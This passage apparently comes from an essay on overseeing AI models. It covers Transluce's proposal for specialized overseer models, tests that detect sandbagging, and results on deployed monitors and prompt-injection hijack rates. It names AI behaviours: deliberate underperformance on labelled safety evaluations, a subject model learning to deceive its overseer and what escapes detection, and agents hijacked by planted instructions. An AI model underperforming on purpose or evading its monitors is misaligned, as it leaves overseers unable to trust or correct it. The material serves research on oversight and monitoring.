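Each experiment is a short program. To study sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, a program could give the subject tasks with and without a label saying "safety eval". Another language model would rate the skill of the answers from 0 to 10. The program would then record whether the label lowered the average rating by more than 1.5 points, followed by a description of the tasks. Because the result comes first, an overseer that learned to predict such records in order would have to work out which tasks produce a large gap. An auditor could later ask the overseer which tasks the subject is likely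 to sandbag on, and run the program to check.

Transluce hopes to create about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, totaling about a trillion tokens. It argues that the training data can never be wrong, because running a program gives the true output. But the output can depend on a language model's rating, so the overseer could learn to predict that model's mistakes along with real sandbagging.

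Transluce proposes to test transfer by training a model on about 100 oversight tasks, fine-tuning it on one of them, and comparing it with a model trained on that task alone. This would show whether detection objectives help one another, but not whether training on ordinary tasks helps detection, since both models would train only on oversight tasks. The proposal has no results yet.

The case for specialized overseers is that they may need large amounts of relevant data more than general capability. Prompts that make a model misbehave can be hard to find but easy to check, so a program can reward successful searches automatically. Transluce fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to describe what activates individual neurons, and it did better than GPT-4, a much larger general model. Smaller overseers would also be cheaper and may be less likely to develop goals of their own.

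One objection is that a subject could learn to deceive its overseer as it becomes more capable, even if the overseer is better than people at judging the subject's work. The risk is greatest when developers use the overseer's verdicts to train the subject. Using the overseer only for audits would give the subject fewer chances to learn what escapes detection, but would also make the overseer less useful. The neuron example doesn't address this objection, because it involves no attempt to deceive and researchers can check a description against measured activations.

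For monitoring agents, the evidence currently favors prompting a strong general model. More capable monitors caught more side tasks in METR's tests, and Storf and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not significantly improve on a well-chosen prompt. The case for specialized training is stronger when developers have plenty of labels and must check huge volumes of text cheaply, as in jailbreak detection.

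### What deployment can show

A system in daily use shows that its design works well enough for people to keep it and that the developer can afford it, but the developer would also have to run an alternative to show that the design is the best one.

Most published comparisons are with people or with no overseer. Anthropic paid testers to do coding work and showed each one a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the Claude Code monitor blocked 89%. This is strong evidence that the monitor is better than a person clicking through approval requests, but it doesn't show whether a fine-tuned monitor would catch more.

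Comparisons between companies can also mislead. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions never hijacked the latest Claude models in auto mode, but hijacked GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review in 5.83% of attempts. Without these safeguards, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So almost all of the difference between the two companies' results came from the agents, and Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

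Codex is the clearest deployed case of a single model trained both to write code and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues found that its code reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Developers changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. The reviewer is therefore still useful on code written by the same model. But these figures don't include the bugs it missed, and OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a separately trained reviewer.

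Developers already have a way to make such comparisons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured refusals by running their final system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. A company could run a prompted monitor and a fine-tuned one side by side this way. It would quickly learn which raised more false alarms, but comparing missed misbehavior would take much longer. Anthropic's 17% miss rate on real overeager actions, for example, is only about nine misses, and if another monitor missed six, the difference could be due to chance.
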